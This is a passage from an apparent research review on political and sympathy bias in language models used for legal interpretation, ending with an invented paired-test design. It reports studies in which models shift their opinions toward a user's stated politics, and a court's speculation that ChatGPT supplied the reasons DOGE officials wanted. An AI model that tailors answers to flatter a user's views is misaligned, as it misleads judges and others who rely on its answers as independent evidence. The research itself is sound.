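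The sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is also ambiguous. It describes the asker, but a model could easily treat it as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably accounts for some of the shift. Their best evidence that it doesn't account for all of the shift comes from a version in which the asker claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. That claim is hard to read as a request to role-play, but it also moved the answers to the right, by a smaller amount.

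All six models leaned left on all three questionnaires when the prompt didn't identify the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel also introduced the asker as a student doing civics homework, an ordinary American or a retiree. These introductions changed the average distance from Democrats by at most 0.035, compared with 0.47 on the same questions when the asker was introduced as a conservative Republican. A user who doesn't reveal any politics is therefore likely to get a left-leaning opinion from these models.

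### What a judge's prompt might give away

Törnberg and Schimmel asked for opinions on policy, not for the meaning of words, so applying their result to courts requires an inference. A question about the meaning of "landscaping" leaves little room for political tilt. The risk of tilt is probably greater in a case like *Bostock*, where the political significance of each reading is obvious.

Judges are unlikely to announce their party, but they might paste in a draft opinion, or write "illegal alien" where another judge would write "undocumented immigrant". If a model adapts to such cues as it did to the stated identities, a conservative judge and a liberal judge could ask what the same statute means and each get support for their own reading. Each might then cite the model's answer as independent evidence. An advocate who mentions representing the employer could also get a more favorable answer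 without trying to manipulate the model. The Georgetown researchers had already shown, by making small edits to Newsom's questions, that a harmless-looking addition can steer an answer.

Newsom's remedy of publishing the prompt would help only if the cue is in the prompt. If the chatbot also draws on the user's earlier conversations, two judges could publish identical questions and not know why the answers differ. A judge can reduce this risk by using an account with no stored history, and could also ask the question as each party's lawyer to see whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer is poor evidence for either side.

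### Choosing the criterion: the humanities grants

A person can also tilt the result by deciding what counts as a "yes". A recent example involves government grant review rather than statutory interpretation. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) ruled that the Trump administration acted unlawfully when it canceled more than 1,400 grants in April 2025. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and literature.

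The administration had ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated the agency's grants by how closely they related to DEI and similar themes. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting unit, then took over the review. One of them, Justin Fox, looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and then explaining briefly. Fox didn't define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

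ChatGPT answered yes for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, a history of American women in Paris, and a project to recover ancient Jewish writings. It also answered yes for a project to digitize old books with movable flaps, because this would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts". For a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, it summarized the project and added "#DEI".

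McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That would be sycophancy much like what Törnberg and Schimmel measured, but the judge was speculating, and nobody in the case tested the idea. The wording of the question is enough to explain many of the answers. A history of women in Paris does relate to diversity in some way, and the words "at all" made any connection sufficient. In one order, the president had told agencies to look for grantees funded to provide or advance DEI programs, a much narrower category. The broad wording doesn't explain the plastics answer, which could be sycophancy or just a mistake. Asking a narrower question about the same grants would have shown how many of the yes answers depended on "at all".

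The government argued that there was no constitutional problem because any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this and compared it to a comedy character's line, "The devil made me do it" (The Spokesman-Review, *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*). She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" (WTOP News, *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, 2026). According to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), she reasoned that the classifications were "the Government's own" because DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, decided that any relation to DEI counted against a grant, and then adopted ChatGPT's answers to justify the cancellations.

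She held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that Congress had not given DOGE the authority to make them. The lack of authority alone would have made the cancellations unlawful, even if every answer from ChatGPT had been sensible.

It's hard to tell how much ChatGPT changed the outcome. Ascher writes that DOGE adopted ChatGPT's outputs wholesale as the basis for more than 1,400 cancellations. But McMahon writes that the officials also used keyword searches, the NEH staff's ratings and the fact that the Biden administration had awarded the grants. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years were kept, so most would probably have been canceled whatever ChatGPT answered. When the agency's acting chairman asked the officials to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no link to DEI, they refused.

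McMahon didn't find that ChatGPT leans left or right, and nobody in the case used it to interpret a statute. She read the NEH's statute herself and found that Congress had told the agency to support work reflecting the country's diversity, including the culture of minority communities. DOGE had treated that as grounds for cancellation.

This bears on legal interpretation by analogy. A judge who asks a chatbot whether a word could possibly cover a case sets a similarly low bar, as Arbel and Hoffman did when they asked about the Ellington contract. If McMahon's reasoning about responsibility applies to judges too, a judge who relies on such an answer can't blame the chatbot for it.

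### The company behind the model

Even a judge who reveals nothing and chooses a fair criterion still has to use a model that somebody else built. In *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) make this their main objection to asking chatbots what words mean. They argue that a model's answers reflect its developer's choices, and that the developer may have a commercial or political interest in the result.

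Curl and colleagues give several examples of developers' control over their models. Anthropic published a list of principles it used to train its assistant, including some drawn from the UN's declaration of human rights. Curl and colleagues don't object to most of these principles, but they do object to a private company choosing them. Elon Musk's company xAI instructed its Grok 3 model to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company's head of engineering said that an employee had added the instruction without permission and that the company had since removed it. Grok later brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused to discuss Tiananmen Square.

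In a small test, Curl and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o3-mini for examples of legislation that could inspire a law aimed at large technology companies like OpenAI, and it refused. When they asked about Anthropic instead, it suggested the European Union's Digital Markets Act. The difference appears to favor OpenAI, but a single refusal is weak evidence of a deliberate rule, because models can refuse one wording of a request and accept another.

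A developer can distort a model's word use without trying to. Some users noticed that ChatGPT used the word "delve" far more often than Americans do. Curl and colleagues' explanation is that workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common in formal English, produced much of the data for ChatGPT's later training. The example concerns which words a model uses, not how it interprets them, but it counts against Newsom's assumption that a chatbot reflects how ordinary Americans write.

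These examples show that companies can change what a model says about a chosen subject, that outsiders may find out only by accident, and that at least one change favored the company's owner. None shows a company changing how a model interprets a contract or statute, but Curl and colleagues worry that a company could train a model to read contracts in favor of Musk's businesses. An ordinary political audit would probably miss this, because it tests for a lean to the left or right, and a lean toward one company needn't be either.

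How much influence a developer has depends partly on how much the later training changes a model. Curl and colleagues think this training distorts a model's language much more than the original training text does. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that it shifts political opinions relatively little. Both could be right, since a model's political opinions might stay much the same while its answers to questions about words change. The swings that instruction tuning caused in the Georgetown test support Curl and colleagues' view that the effect is large, but they don't show a political direction.

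Judges have cited dictionaries for generations, and dictionaries have publishers too, but Curl and colleagues argue that judges are likely to defer more to a chatbot. A dictionary defines a word and leaves the judge to apply it, while a chatbot can say whether a particular trampoline is landscaping. Corpus linguistics can also address a specific context, but it takes time and skill, so fewer judges will be tempted to use it. This is a good argument against asking a chatbot to decide the case, but a weaker one against Newsom's advice to ask only for a general definition.

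They mention a stronger difference only in passing, when they compare chatbots to law clerks and note that a company can alter its model at any time. A printed dictionary can't change after someone files a lawsuit. Its publisher didn't know who the parties would be, and both sides can consult the same edition. A company can change its chatbot while a case is pending, even a case in which it has an interest, and the parties may never know. The open models that Waldon and colleagues recommend would give a court some of the dictionary's advantage if the court kept a copy from before the dispute, but the copy would still contain every choice the developer had already made.

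## Posner and Saran: sympathy, precedent and legal rules

Judges can depart from the law because of their politics or their sympathy for one of the parties. Sympathy is easier to study because researchers can make a defendant more or less likeable without changing the legal question. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a war-crimes appeal that other researchers had already used to test federal judges. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they gave newer models a car-accident dispute that federal judges had also been given.

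### A war-crimes appeal in four versions

The first experiment comes from *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* by Spamann and Klöhn (2016). They adapted a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and asked 31 U.S. federal judges whether to affirm the conviction. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, for legally irrelevant reasons. The judges also received a precedent that favored either the conviction or the defendant's appeal.

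The table shows how two imaginary judges would decide the four versions. One cares only about the precedent, and the other only about the defendant.

| Defendant | Precedent favors | Judge who follows only precedent | Judge who follows only sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | The conviction | Affirms | Reverses |
| Sympathetic | The appeal | Reverses | Reverses |
| Unsympathetic | The conviction | Affirms | Affirms |
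| Unsympathetic | The appeal | Reverses | Affirms |

The real judges behaved more like a judge who follows sympathy. Their affirmance rate differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

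With only about 15 judges per defendant, the 45 points have a margin of error of around 30 points. A real effect of precedent could also have gone undetected in such a small group.

In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the same case to 91 students from elite American law schools and found the reverse. The precedent strongly affected the students' decisions, and sympathy didn't.

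GPT-4o's results resembled the students'. Precedent had a strong effect on its decisions and sympathy had none. Posner and Saran call it a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the legal rules strictly and sets aside considerations such as fairness or sympathy.

Posner and Saran also write that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did. This is clearly true for sympathy, which Spamann and Klöhn had made legally irrelevant, but less clearly true for precedent. Spamann and Klöhn describe their precedent as weak, which suggests that a judge could reasonably have given it little weight. A model that decides the case on a weak precedent may be giving it too much weight.

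GPT-4o's training data may also have included material about the experiment. The tribunal's case and the 2016 article were both public, and the article explains that the defendant's characteristics are irrelevant. A model that had learned this from the article would appear unaffected by sympathy in this case but might still be affected by it in another.

### Trying to make the model less strict

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They describe the attempts in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and they lightly edited. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Even when its responses acknowledged the sympathetic facts, they dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran reported "little success" with these prompts in January 2025 and changed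 this to "no success" in the version they revised that October.

Several failed prompts on one case are weak evidence for the summary's suggestion that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, and prompts had more effect in a larger study. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less formalist, though they remained far more rigid than people.

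The basic instruction mattered much more. The models largely ignored justice when Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice, while people balanced the two.

How strictly these models apply the law seems to depend on what the user asks for. A lawyer with a sympathetic client and a weak legal argument could ask for the "just" result, and one with the opposite problem could ask what the law requires. Each could report the answer truthfully. A judge who saw only the answers, and not the different questions behind them, might think the model's reading of the law had changed.

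Irrelevant factors other than sympathy can also influence a legal decision. Wills and coauthors gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified criminal cases and varied the order of the evidence and whether the model had to evaluate the case partway through. These changes affected GPT-4o's judgments and, to a lesser degree, GPT-5.2's. Rewriting the prompt didn't reliably remove the effect. A model can therefore disregard a defendant's character and still be influenced by the order of the evidence.

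### Kansas law or Nebraska law

The second experiment repeats one by Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car-accident case. The case posed a choice-of-law problem, in which a court in one state had to choose between the laws of two others, Kansas and Nebraska. The choice affected how much the injured person could get, because the law would sometimes limit the damages.

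Klerman and Spamann varied the state where the court sat, the case's connections to Kansas and Nebraska, and whether the facts made the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic. Each factor had two options, which produced eight versions of the case, with about eight judges per version.

The court sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota because those states choose between laws in different ways. Wyoming uses a rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a standard that asks which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. A standard leaves more to the judge's discretion. Klerman and Spamann write that critics of such standards expect judges to use this discretion in biased ways (summary of their study, posted by Tobias Lutzi on the blog Conflict of Laws, 2023).

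Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. They found no evidence that sympathy influenced the judges.

Posner and Saran report that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct law every time, under both the rule and the standard, while some of the other models they tested made errors. They take the two best models' results as a sign that LLMs are becoming more formalist as they improve. The human judges were inconsistent. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner said the judges occasionally made factual or legal errors.

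Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, a definition they took from Klerman and Spamann. Errors are easy to identify in the Wyoming versions, where the location of the accident determines which law applies. In the South Dakota versions, the judge must first decide which state has the more significant relationship to the dispute. Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge who departs from the surface reading of a standard may be using the discretion it grants. A perfect score on the South Dakota versions therefore means that the model always reached the answer the researchers expected.

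The judges' departures from the law may also have been deliberate. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. Carelessness should produce errors in both directions, with some judges missing a cap and others applying one where the law had none. If most of the errors favored full compensation, some judges may have thought it unfair to award an injured person less than the accident had cost.

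This experiment also adds less than the first to the evidence about sympathy. GPT-5's decisions did not depend on which party was more sympathetic, but as far as Klerman and Spamann could tell, neither did the judges'. The war-crimes appeal is the only one of the two experiments in which a sympathetic description swayed people but not a model.

### Is a strict judge a better judge?

Posner and Saran doubt that GPT-4o's strictness makes it a good judge. They argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result, and that this apparent weakness is a strength. They also point to the law students, writing that unless students are better judges than professionals, "we are forced to conclude that GPT is a ...". Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge in Kansas City, reported that this part of the study "cracked us up" (Norton 2025).

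The comparison with students is a weak argument. Students are worse judges for many reasons, such as never having run a trial, and it doesn't follow that everything they do differently is a mistake. They might well be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's personality.

The argument about bad results is better, but it fits the war-crimes case poorly. Sympathy led the judges to treat two defendants differently under the same rule, for reasons unrelated to guilt, rather than to notice that a rule was unjust. A defendant's character can properly affect a sentence, but these judges were deciding whether to affirm a conviction. Because their written reasons did not mention the defendant's character, the losing side would have had nothing to challenge on appeal.

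The choice-of-law case is a stronger example for Posner and Saran. A judge who refuses to cap an injured person's damages may, understandably, be correcting for a harsh law. A formalist would reply that the legislature wrote the cap and that a judge who ignores it is doing the legislature's job. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran leave the question open. They describe human judgment as a "sometimes-bumbling discretion that smooths away the sharper edges of the law", and ask whether models that lack this discretion are better or worse than human judges.

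Posner and Saran also doubt the practical value of strictness. Claude's draft of their summary suggested using GPT-4o where strict application of the rules is desirable and emotion might cloud judgment, but they added in brackets that they were skeptical that many such cases exist.

In his lecture, Posner suggested that the models are formalist because they learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning that judges publish, and have no access to what actually influenced the judges' decisions. The 2016 experiment supports this, because the judges' written reasons omitted the factor that best predicted their decisions. A model trained on thousands of opinions like those would learn that courts talk about precedent. Law students read the same kind of opinions, which may be why their results were so similar to the models'.

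Posner also objected that the reasons an AI system gives may not be what produced its decision. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the judges in the war-crimes experiment. He prefers human judges in close cases for a different reason. He wants a person to toss the coin, "so we can argue about it".

### Telling people to stick to the text

If sympathy can sway judges, a court might want to reduce its influence without handing the case to a machine. In *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, Katz tested whether the method of interpretation can reduce it, which also directly tests part of the constraint hypothesis.

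Katz recruited 300 American laypeople and later 339 Israeli legal practitioners, 18 of whom had served as judges. Everyone read four disputes over ambiguous rules. In one, passengers were entitled to $400 if the "commencement of flight" was at least eight hours late. The plane left the terminal 7 hours and 55 minutes late and took off 8 hours and 2 minutes late. Some participants read about a passenger who rarely complained and had suffered a serious inconvenience because of the crew's negligence. Others read about a habitual complainer whom bad weather had barely inconvenienced. Another dispute was over whether leaving out containers of drinking water was littering. In one version the water was for hikers, and in the other it was for drug smugglers.

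Katz told each participant to focus on the plain meaning of the text, the legislature's intention or good policy. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more support the sympathetic person got than the unsympathetic one.

| Instruction | Laypeople, all four disputes | Practitioners, flight and littering disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain meaning | −1.5 | 8.6 |
| Legislature's intention | 21.7 | 25 |
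| Policy | 26.4 | 27.9 |

The effect of sympathy on laypeople disappeared when they focused on plain meaning. Among practitioners, it was about a third as large as under the other instructions. The practitioners' column covers only the two disputes in which sympathy had a significant effect on them, so it overstates how much sympathy swayed them in general. In Katz's planned analysis of all four disputes, focusing on plain meaning also reduced the effect.

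Katz's participants did not rate the rules as clearer under the plain-meaning instruction, and their decisions were mostly less predictable. These results do not support the usual textualist claim that a text constrains judges because it is clearer than anyone's guess about intentions. Katz suggests that the instruction works by narrowing people's focus, so they pay less attention to who the passenger is.

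The flight rule itself may have helped because, unlike some statutes, it specified which facts were irrelevant. It granted compensation "regardless of fault" and regardless of the damage to the passenger, so anyone who read it closely had a reason to disregard the crew's negligence and the passenger's inconvenience.

Katz also didn't give participants any legislative history or information about the rule's purpose. Those who had to consider intention or policy could only guess, so sympathy could easily influence their answers. The experiment therefore doesn't test the purposivists' claim that good evidence of a statute's purpose can constrain a judge more than an ambiguous text does.

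### Why this doesn't establish political neutrality

Sympathy, an influence from outside the law, swayed federal judges but not GPT-4o. This result doesn't show whether a model's politics would shape its reading of a statute, because neither of Posner and Saran's experiments varied which political side would benefit from the ruling.

Resisting one outside influence is also a poor guide to resisting another. Katz describes a 2016 experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which laypeople and law students read ambiguous rules in favor of people who shared their politics, while judges and lawyers didn't. In the war-crimes case, students had resisted sympathy and judges had given in to it. The participants and cases were different, but if GPT-4o really decides like a law student, it might be swayed by politics even though it resists sympathy.

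GPT-4o and GPT-5 were also among the six models whose political opinions moved to the right when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. The shift was in opinions, not legal rulings, but it shows that a model can disregard a defendant's character and still adjust its answers to suit the user.

Neither experiment tested how a model decides when the law is unclear. The car-accident case had an answer that the researchers could mark as correct, and the war-crimes appeal came with a precedent to follow. A model that followed every clear rule and precedent but sided with the employer whenever the law was unclear could score perfectly in both. Posner and Saran's results suggest that GPT-4o, like Judge Rosenbaum in *Deleon*, would follow the precedents on "physically restrained", but they don't show how it would read the words without those precedents.

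Focusing on the text has not kept politics out of human judging either. Katz cites a study by James Brudney and Corey Ditslear of 632 Supreme Court decisions on workplace law from 1969 to 2003, which found that liberal and conservative justices both used rules about language to support results that matched their politics. Frank Cross found the same pattern for the plain-meaning rule in 120 decisions from 1994 to 2002. These studies can't show what the justices would have done with another method, but they suggest that an instruction to read the plain text, which worked well against sympathy for an airline passenger, may do much less to curb a political preference.

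## Testing whether political leaning changes a reading of the law

To test whether political leaning changes a reading of the law, a researcher has to vary the politics while keeping the legal question the same, just as Posner and Saran varied sympathy. Researchers have come closer to doing this with human judges than with LLMs.

### Supreme Court opinions over 54 terms

James Brudney's earlier study found that liberal and conservative justices both used rules about language to support the results they preferred. *Does Textualism Constrain Supreme Court Justices?* (Brudney and Baum 2026) tests the constraint hypothesis directly, using more than 660 decisions on labor and employment statutes from 1969 to 2024. Such cases make up roughly a quarter of the Court's statutory docket. In most of them, the worker or union is obviously the liberal side and the employer the conservative one.

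Brudney and Baum looked at which sources the justice who wrote each majority opinion relied on, such as ordinary meaning, dictionaries, purpose or legislative history (the record of a bill's passage through Congress). They compared the results with that justice's ideology. If ordinary meaning restrains judges, conservative justices should reach liberal results more often in opinions that rely on it than in opinions that don't, and liberal justices should reach conservative results more often.

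They found virtually no such effect. Anita Krishnakumar, who reviewed a 2025 draft for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, describes the opposite pattern. Under Chief Justices Rehnquist and Roberts, justices on both sides reached the result that fit their politics more often when they relied on ordinary meaning than when they didn't. Under Chief Justice Burger, whose tenure ended in 1986, conservative justices were substantially more likely to reach a liberal result when they relied on legislative history, which textualists consider easy to manipulate. This reversed under his successors, perhaps because justices who think a source is easy to manipulate feel free to manipulate it.

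According to Krishnakumar, the Court's majority opinions cited dictionary definitions in 1 percent of cases in the 1969 to 1976 terms and in 30.6 percent in the 2014 to 2023 terms. References to purpose fell from 84.5 to 45.8 percent.

Brudney and Baum also compared majority opinions with dissents that relied on the same kind of source. Justices who argued from ordinary meaning disagreed about what the same words meant and which words in the statute applied. Justices in the Burger years had disagreed about legislative history in the same two ways.

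These results are correlations, and a textualist could answer them in two ways. First, a justice who has already decided for the employer may add a dictionary definition afterward. If so, the study shows that citing the text doesn't restrain justices, but it doesn't show that sincerely following the text would also fail to restrain them. Second, the Supreme Court tends to take disputes that have divided the lower courts, so it rarely hears a case in which the text is clear enough to settle the matter.

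### Judges who disagreed about marijuana but not about statutes

An experiment can avoid both problems because the researcher writes the cases. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, gave two statutory problems, one about littering and one about disclosure, to 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. They designed the problems to provoke political bias in people without legal training. They measured participants' values by agreement with four statements, such as "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country."

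In this experiment, which Katz cites, judges and lawyers kept their politics out of their answers, while the public and the law students didn't. The students were only a little less biased than the public. The judges did so even though their values divided them, like the public, on climate change and marijuana legalization.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Brudney and Baum. The state judges were answering two short, invented problems with nothing at stake, while the justices were deciding real cases that were hard enough to reach them. The finding still shows that readers with strong political opinions can sometimes keep them out of their reading of a statute, so an LLM that answers policy questions like a Democrat won't necessarily read statutes like one. Aldahoul and colleagues had already found that a model's place on a policy survey poorly predicted where it fell among the justices.

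### GPT-4 and the Italian Constitutional Court

The closest test of an LLM's legal arguments, as opposed to its votes, is now dated. *Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions* (Bignotti and Camassa, 2024) tested an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo on a selection of 17 Italian Constitutional Court rulings from 1975 to 2023, on subjects such as abortion, fertility treatment, same-sex parents and assisted suicide. In a typical case, an applicant argues that a law violates the constitution, the State may defend the law, and the Court decides. On these subjects the applicant usually takes the most progressive position of the three.

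GPT-4 first extracted each side's arguments from the ruling and sorted them by the article of the constitution they relied on. It then received a description of the case and argued for its own position, article by article. Bignotti and Camassa converted all the arguments into embeddings and measured how far GPT-4's arguments were from each side's, using the distance formula that Arbel and Hoffman had applied to the flood exclusion.

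Ordinary embedding programs did this badly, because two opposing arguments about embryo research are still closely related. Bignotti and Camassa labeled pairs of arguments by hand as agreeing or opposed, then trained the program to place agreeing arguments closer together and opposing ones further apart. On a separate set of labeled pairs, the best version reached an average precision of 91 percent, which measures how well it ranked one kind of pair above the other.

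The table gives GPT-4's average distance from each side, using a shortened description of the case.

| Court's ruling on the challenge | Distance from applicant | Distance from Court | Distance from State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Inadmissible | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Upheld in part | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Upheld | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

GPT-4's position stayed close to the applicant's whether or not the Court agreed with the applicant. Its arguments were one-sided. On embryo research, for instance, it didn't weigh the protection of embryos against the value of the science. The prompt may have encouraged this one-sidedness by asking for a single definite position.

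Bignotti and Camassa collected five answers for each case. Averaged over the cases, the distance from the applicant varied from 0.21 to 0.26 across the five runs, the distance from the Court from 0.40 to 0.44, and the distance from the State from 0.65 to 0.68. The order was the same in every run, so the result isn't due to chance in a single run. But all five runs used the same prompt, and Choi had shown with thousands of rewordings how much the wording can matter. Bignotti and Camassa also compared the short description with a longer one. The averages barely changed, though in one case GPT-4's conclusion was completely different.

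The bigger difficulty is that the applicant is both the progressive side and the side attacking the law. Even the shortened description included the constitutional question as it was posed in the challenge. A model that tends to agree with any challenge it reads would therefore give readings close to the applicant's, even if it had no political leaning. Adding challenges from the right, such as a conservative applicant attacking a law that permits abortion, would distinguish this tendency from a political one.

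The cases also concern constitutional principles such as equality, which leave far more room for a reader's values than the word "landscaping" does. Bignotti and Camassa acknowledge that 17 bioethics cases from one country are a small sample, and they call their claims "local rather than global".

### Labeling a justice's philosophy

A model could also tilt indirectly, by preferring a method of interpretation that tends to help one political side. Zheng, Lee and colleagues came close to testing this in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (October 2026). They wrote 14 questions on legal philosophy for ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. One question was whether interpretation should follow the text or the purpose behind it, and another was whether the law should favor modern American conservatism or liberalism.

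The models read 220 Supreme Court opinions and labeled the position each one reflected on these questions. They didn't answer the questions themselves, so the study can't show whether a model that favors the text also leans conservative. Zheng and colleagues also don't report how often the textualist and conservative labels went together in the justices' opinions.

Their results are still useful to anyone designing a test of political tilt. Three law-trained annotators labeled the same opinions. Any two of them agreed at least 76 percent of the time on text or purpose. They agreed only 53 percent of the time on conservatism or liberalism, and the models agreed with them about as often. A textualist opinion is apparently much easier to recognize than a conservative one. A researcher who asks people to grade a model's written readings as left or right will therefore get noisy grades, so it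 is safer to decide in advance which answer helps which side.

In a second task, the models predicted how an unnamed justice would answer the main legal question in a case. Given only the facts and the question, they gave the majority's answer 91 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mostly to recall of the decision, which makes famous cases poorly suited to testing for political tilt.

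The models predicted dissenters better when they received a profile of the justice's past positions on the 14 questions. With one way of building the profile, overall accuracy rose about 12 points above the 50 percent expected without a profile. When Zheng and colleagues removed the question about conservatism, the gain was still about 10 points. The other 13 questions also carry political information, since they cover subjects such as equality and deference to the government, so this result doesn't show that legal philosophy predicts votes independently of politics. Zheng and colleagues write that the two are hard to separate cleanly.

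### Party names, personas and steering

A short search found no published test that gave a model the same statutory clause while swapping the politically favored party or assigning the model different political personas. Researchers have tried similar methods on other tasks. The search did not look separately for models tuned toward a party.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested the effect of party names on LLMs by repeating an experiment in which people had judged whether political statements were positive, negative or neutral. The party's name had biased people only when the party was extreme, but it also biased the LLMs when the party was center-left or center-right. The models are old, and some of the effect may be legitimate, since a party's name can help a reader work out what a statement means. Still, a test using statutes would need a similar design.

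*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had LLMs simulate jurors with ideology scores from −5 (strongly conservative) to 5 (strongly liberal). The conservative jurors gave the highest severity scores and the liberal jurors the lowest, with neutral jurors in between. Studies of human jurors had found that conservatives are more inclined to convict, so the models may just have been portraying their assigned personas accurately. The result shows that an assigned ideology can change a model's judgment about a defendant. It doesn't show how a model behaves without an assigned ideology, or whether ideology changes how it reads a statute.

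Another method is to change a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets from sitting American politicians to find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to partisan identity. Tam reports that steering the model along this direction changes the text it generates. A researcher could steer a model left and then right while asking whether a statute covers a delivery driver. The question would stay the same, so a different answer would show that political leaning can affect the reading. It wouldn't show that the model's usual leaning, without steering, has any effect.

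### A paired test with invented figures

In an invented example, a city ordinance requires a permit for any "organized event" in a park. Fifteen people meet at a picnic table every Saturday to hand out leaflets, and the city fines them for not having a permit. In one version of the question they belong to a gun-control group, and in the other to a gun-rights group. The ordinance applies to all groups alike, so the correct answer about whether they needed a permit must be the same in both versions.

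The researcher writes 40 wordings of the question and puts both versions of each one to a model 400 times. A "yes" means that the group held an organized event and has to pay the fine. For each wording, the researcher calculates

*d* = "yes" rate for the gun-rights group − "yes" rate for the gun-control group

Here are the results for four of the 40 wordings.

| Wording | Gun-control group | Gun-rights group | *d* |
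|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 88% | +6 |
| 2 | 35% | 51% | +16 |
| 3 | 64% | 54% | −10 |
| 4 | 12% | 24% | +12 |

Anyone who used only wording 3 would conclude that the model favors the gun-rights group. The four differences average 6 points in the other direction, but with so few wordings the margin of error is about 18 points, too large to support any conclusion.

Suppose the average over all 40 wordings is also 6 points, and the standard deviation of the differences, a measure of their spread, is 10. The margin of error is then roughly

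2 × 10 / √40 ≈ 3 points

The gap is therefore probably between 3 and 9 points, and rewording noise is an unlikely explanation for it.

The pairing makes this precision possible. The "yes" rates vary widely with the wording, from 12 to 88 percent in the table. Suppose their standard deviation is 27 points. If the researcher had used 40 wordings for one group and a different 40 for the other, the margin of error would have been 2 × 27 × √(2/40), or about 12 points, and the 6-point gap would have been indistinguishable from noise.

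Pairing also removes most of the effect of a tendency to answer "yes", which Purushothama and colleagues found in some small models, because the tendency raises both rates. A very strong tendency would still ruin the test, because a model that answers "yes" every time to both versions shows no difference, however politically tilted it is.

Even a reliable 6-point gap might not be political. The model may have learned to associate gun-rights groups with being well organized. To check, the researcher can add a second ordinance, which waives the parking fee for people attending an "organized event". Under this one, "yes" helps the group. A model tilted against gun-rights groups should answer "yes" less often for them here, while a model that associates them with good organization should answer "yes" more often under both ordinances. Half the difference between the two results separates these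 effects:

tilt = (*d* for the permit − *d* for the waiver) / 2

If the results are +6 and −4, the tilt is 5 points. If they are +6 and +4, the tilt is 1 point, and most of the original gap came from the association.

This still tests only one phrase and one political issue. Suppose the researcher repeats the exercise with 30 pairs of clauses on different issues and finds an average tilt of 4 points toward the left, with a standard deviation of 12 points across pairs. The margin of error is 2 × 12 / √30, or about 4.4 points, so the average tilt could be zero. To narrow that margin, the researcher would need more pairs of clauses. Another thousand wordings of each clause would hardly help, because most of the remaining variation is between pairs.

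The size of the gap also matters. In the table, only wording 2 changes the model's more common answer, from "no" to "yes". Anyone reporting the average tilt should also say how often it changes the verdict, because a group that would be fined either way has a weaker complaint.

### When swapping the parties changes the legal question

Many disputes don't allow such a clean swap. In a dispute over whether someone is an "employee", swapping the worker's and the employer's roles produces a different case, because the statute protects workers and courts sometimes read protective statutes generously. Swapping a prosecutor and a defendant also changes the case, because the rule of lenity favors only the defendant. A model that gave different answers after either swap might be applying the law correctly.

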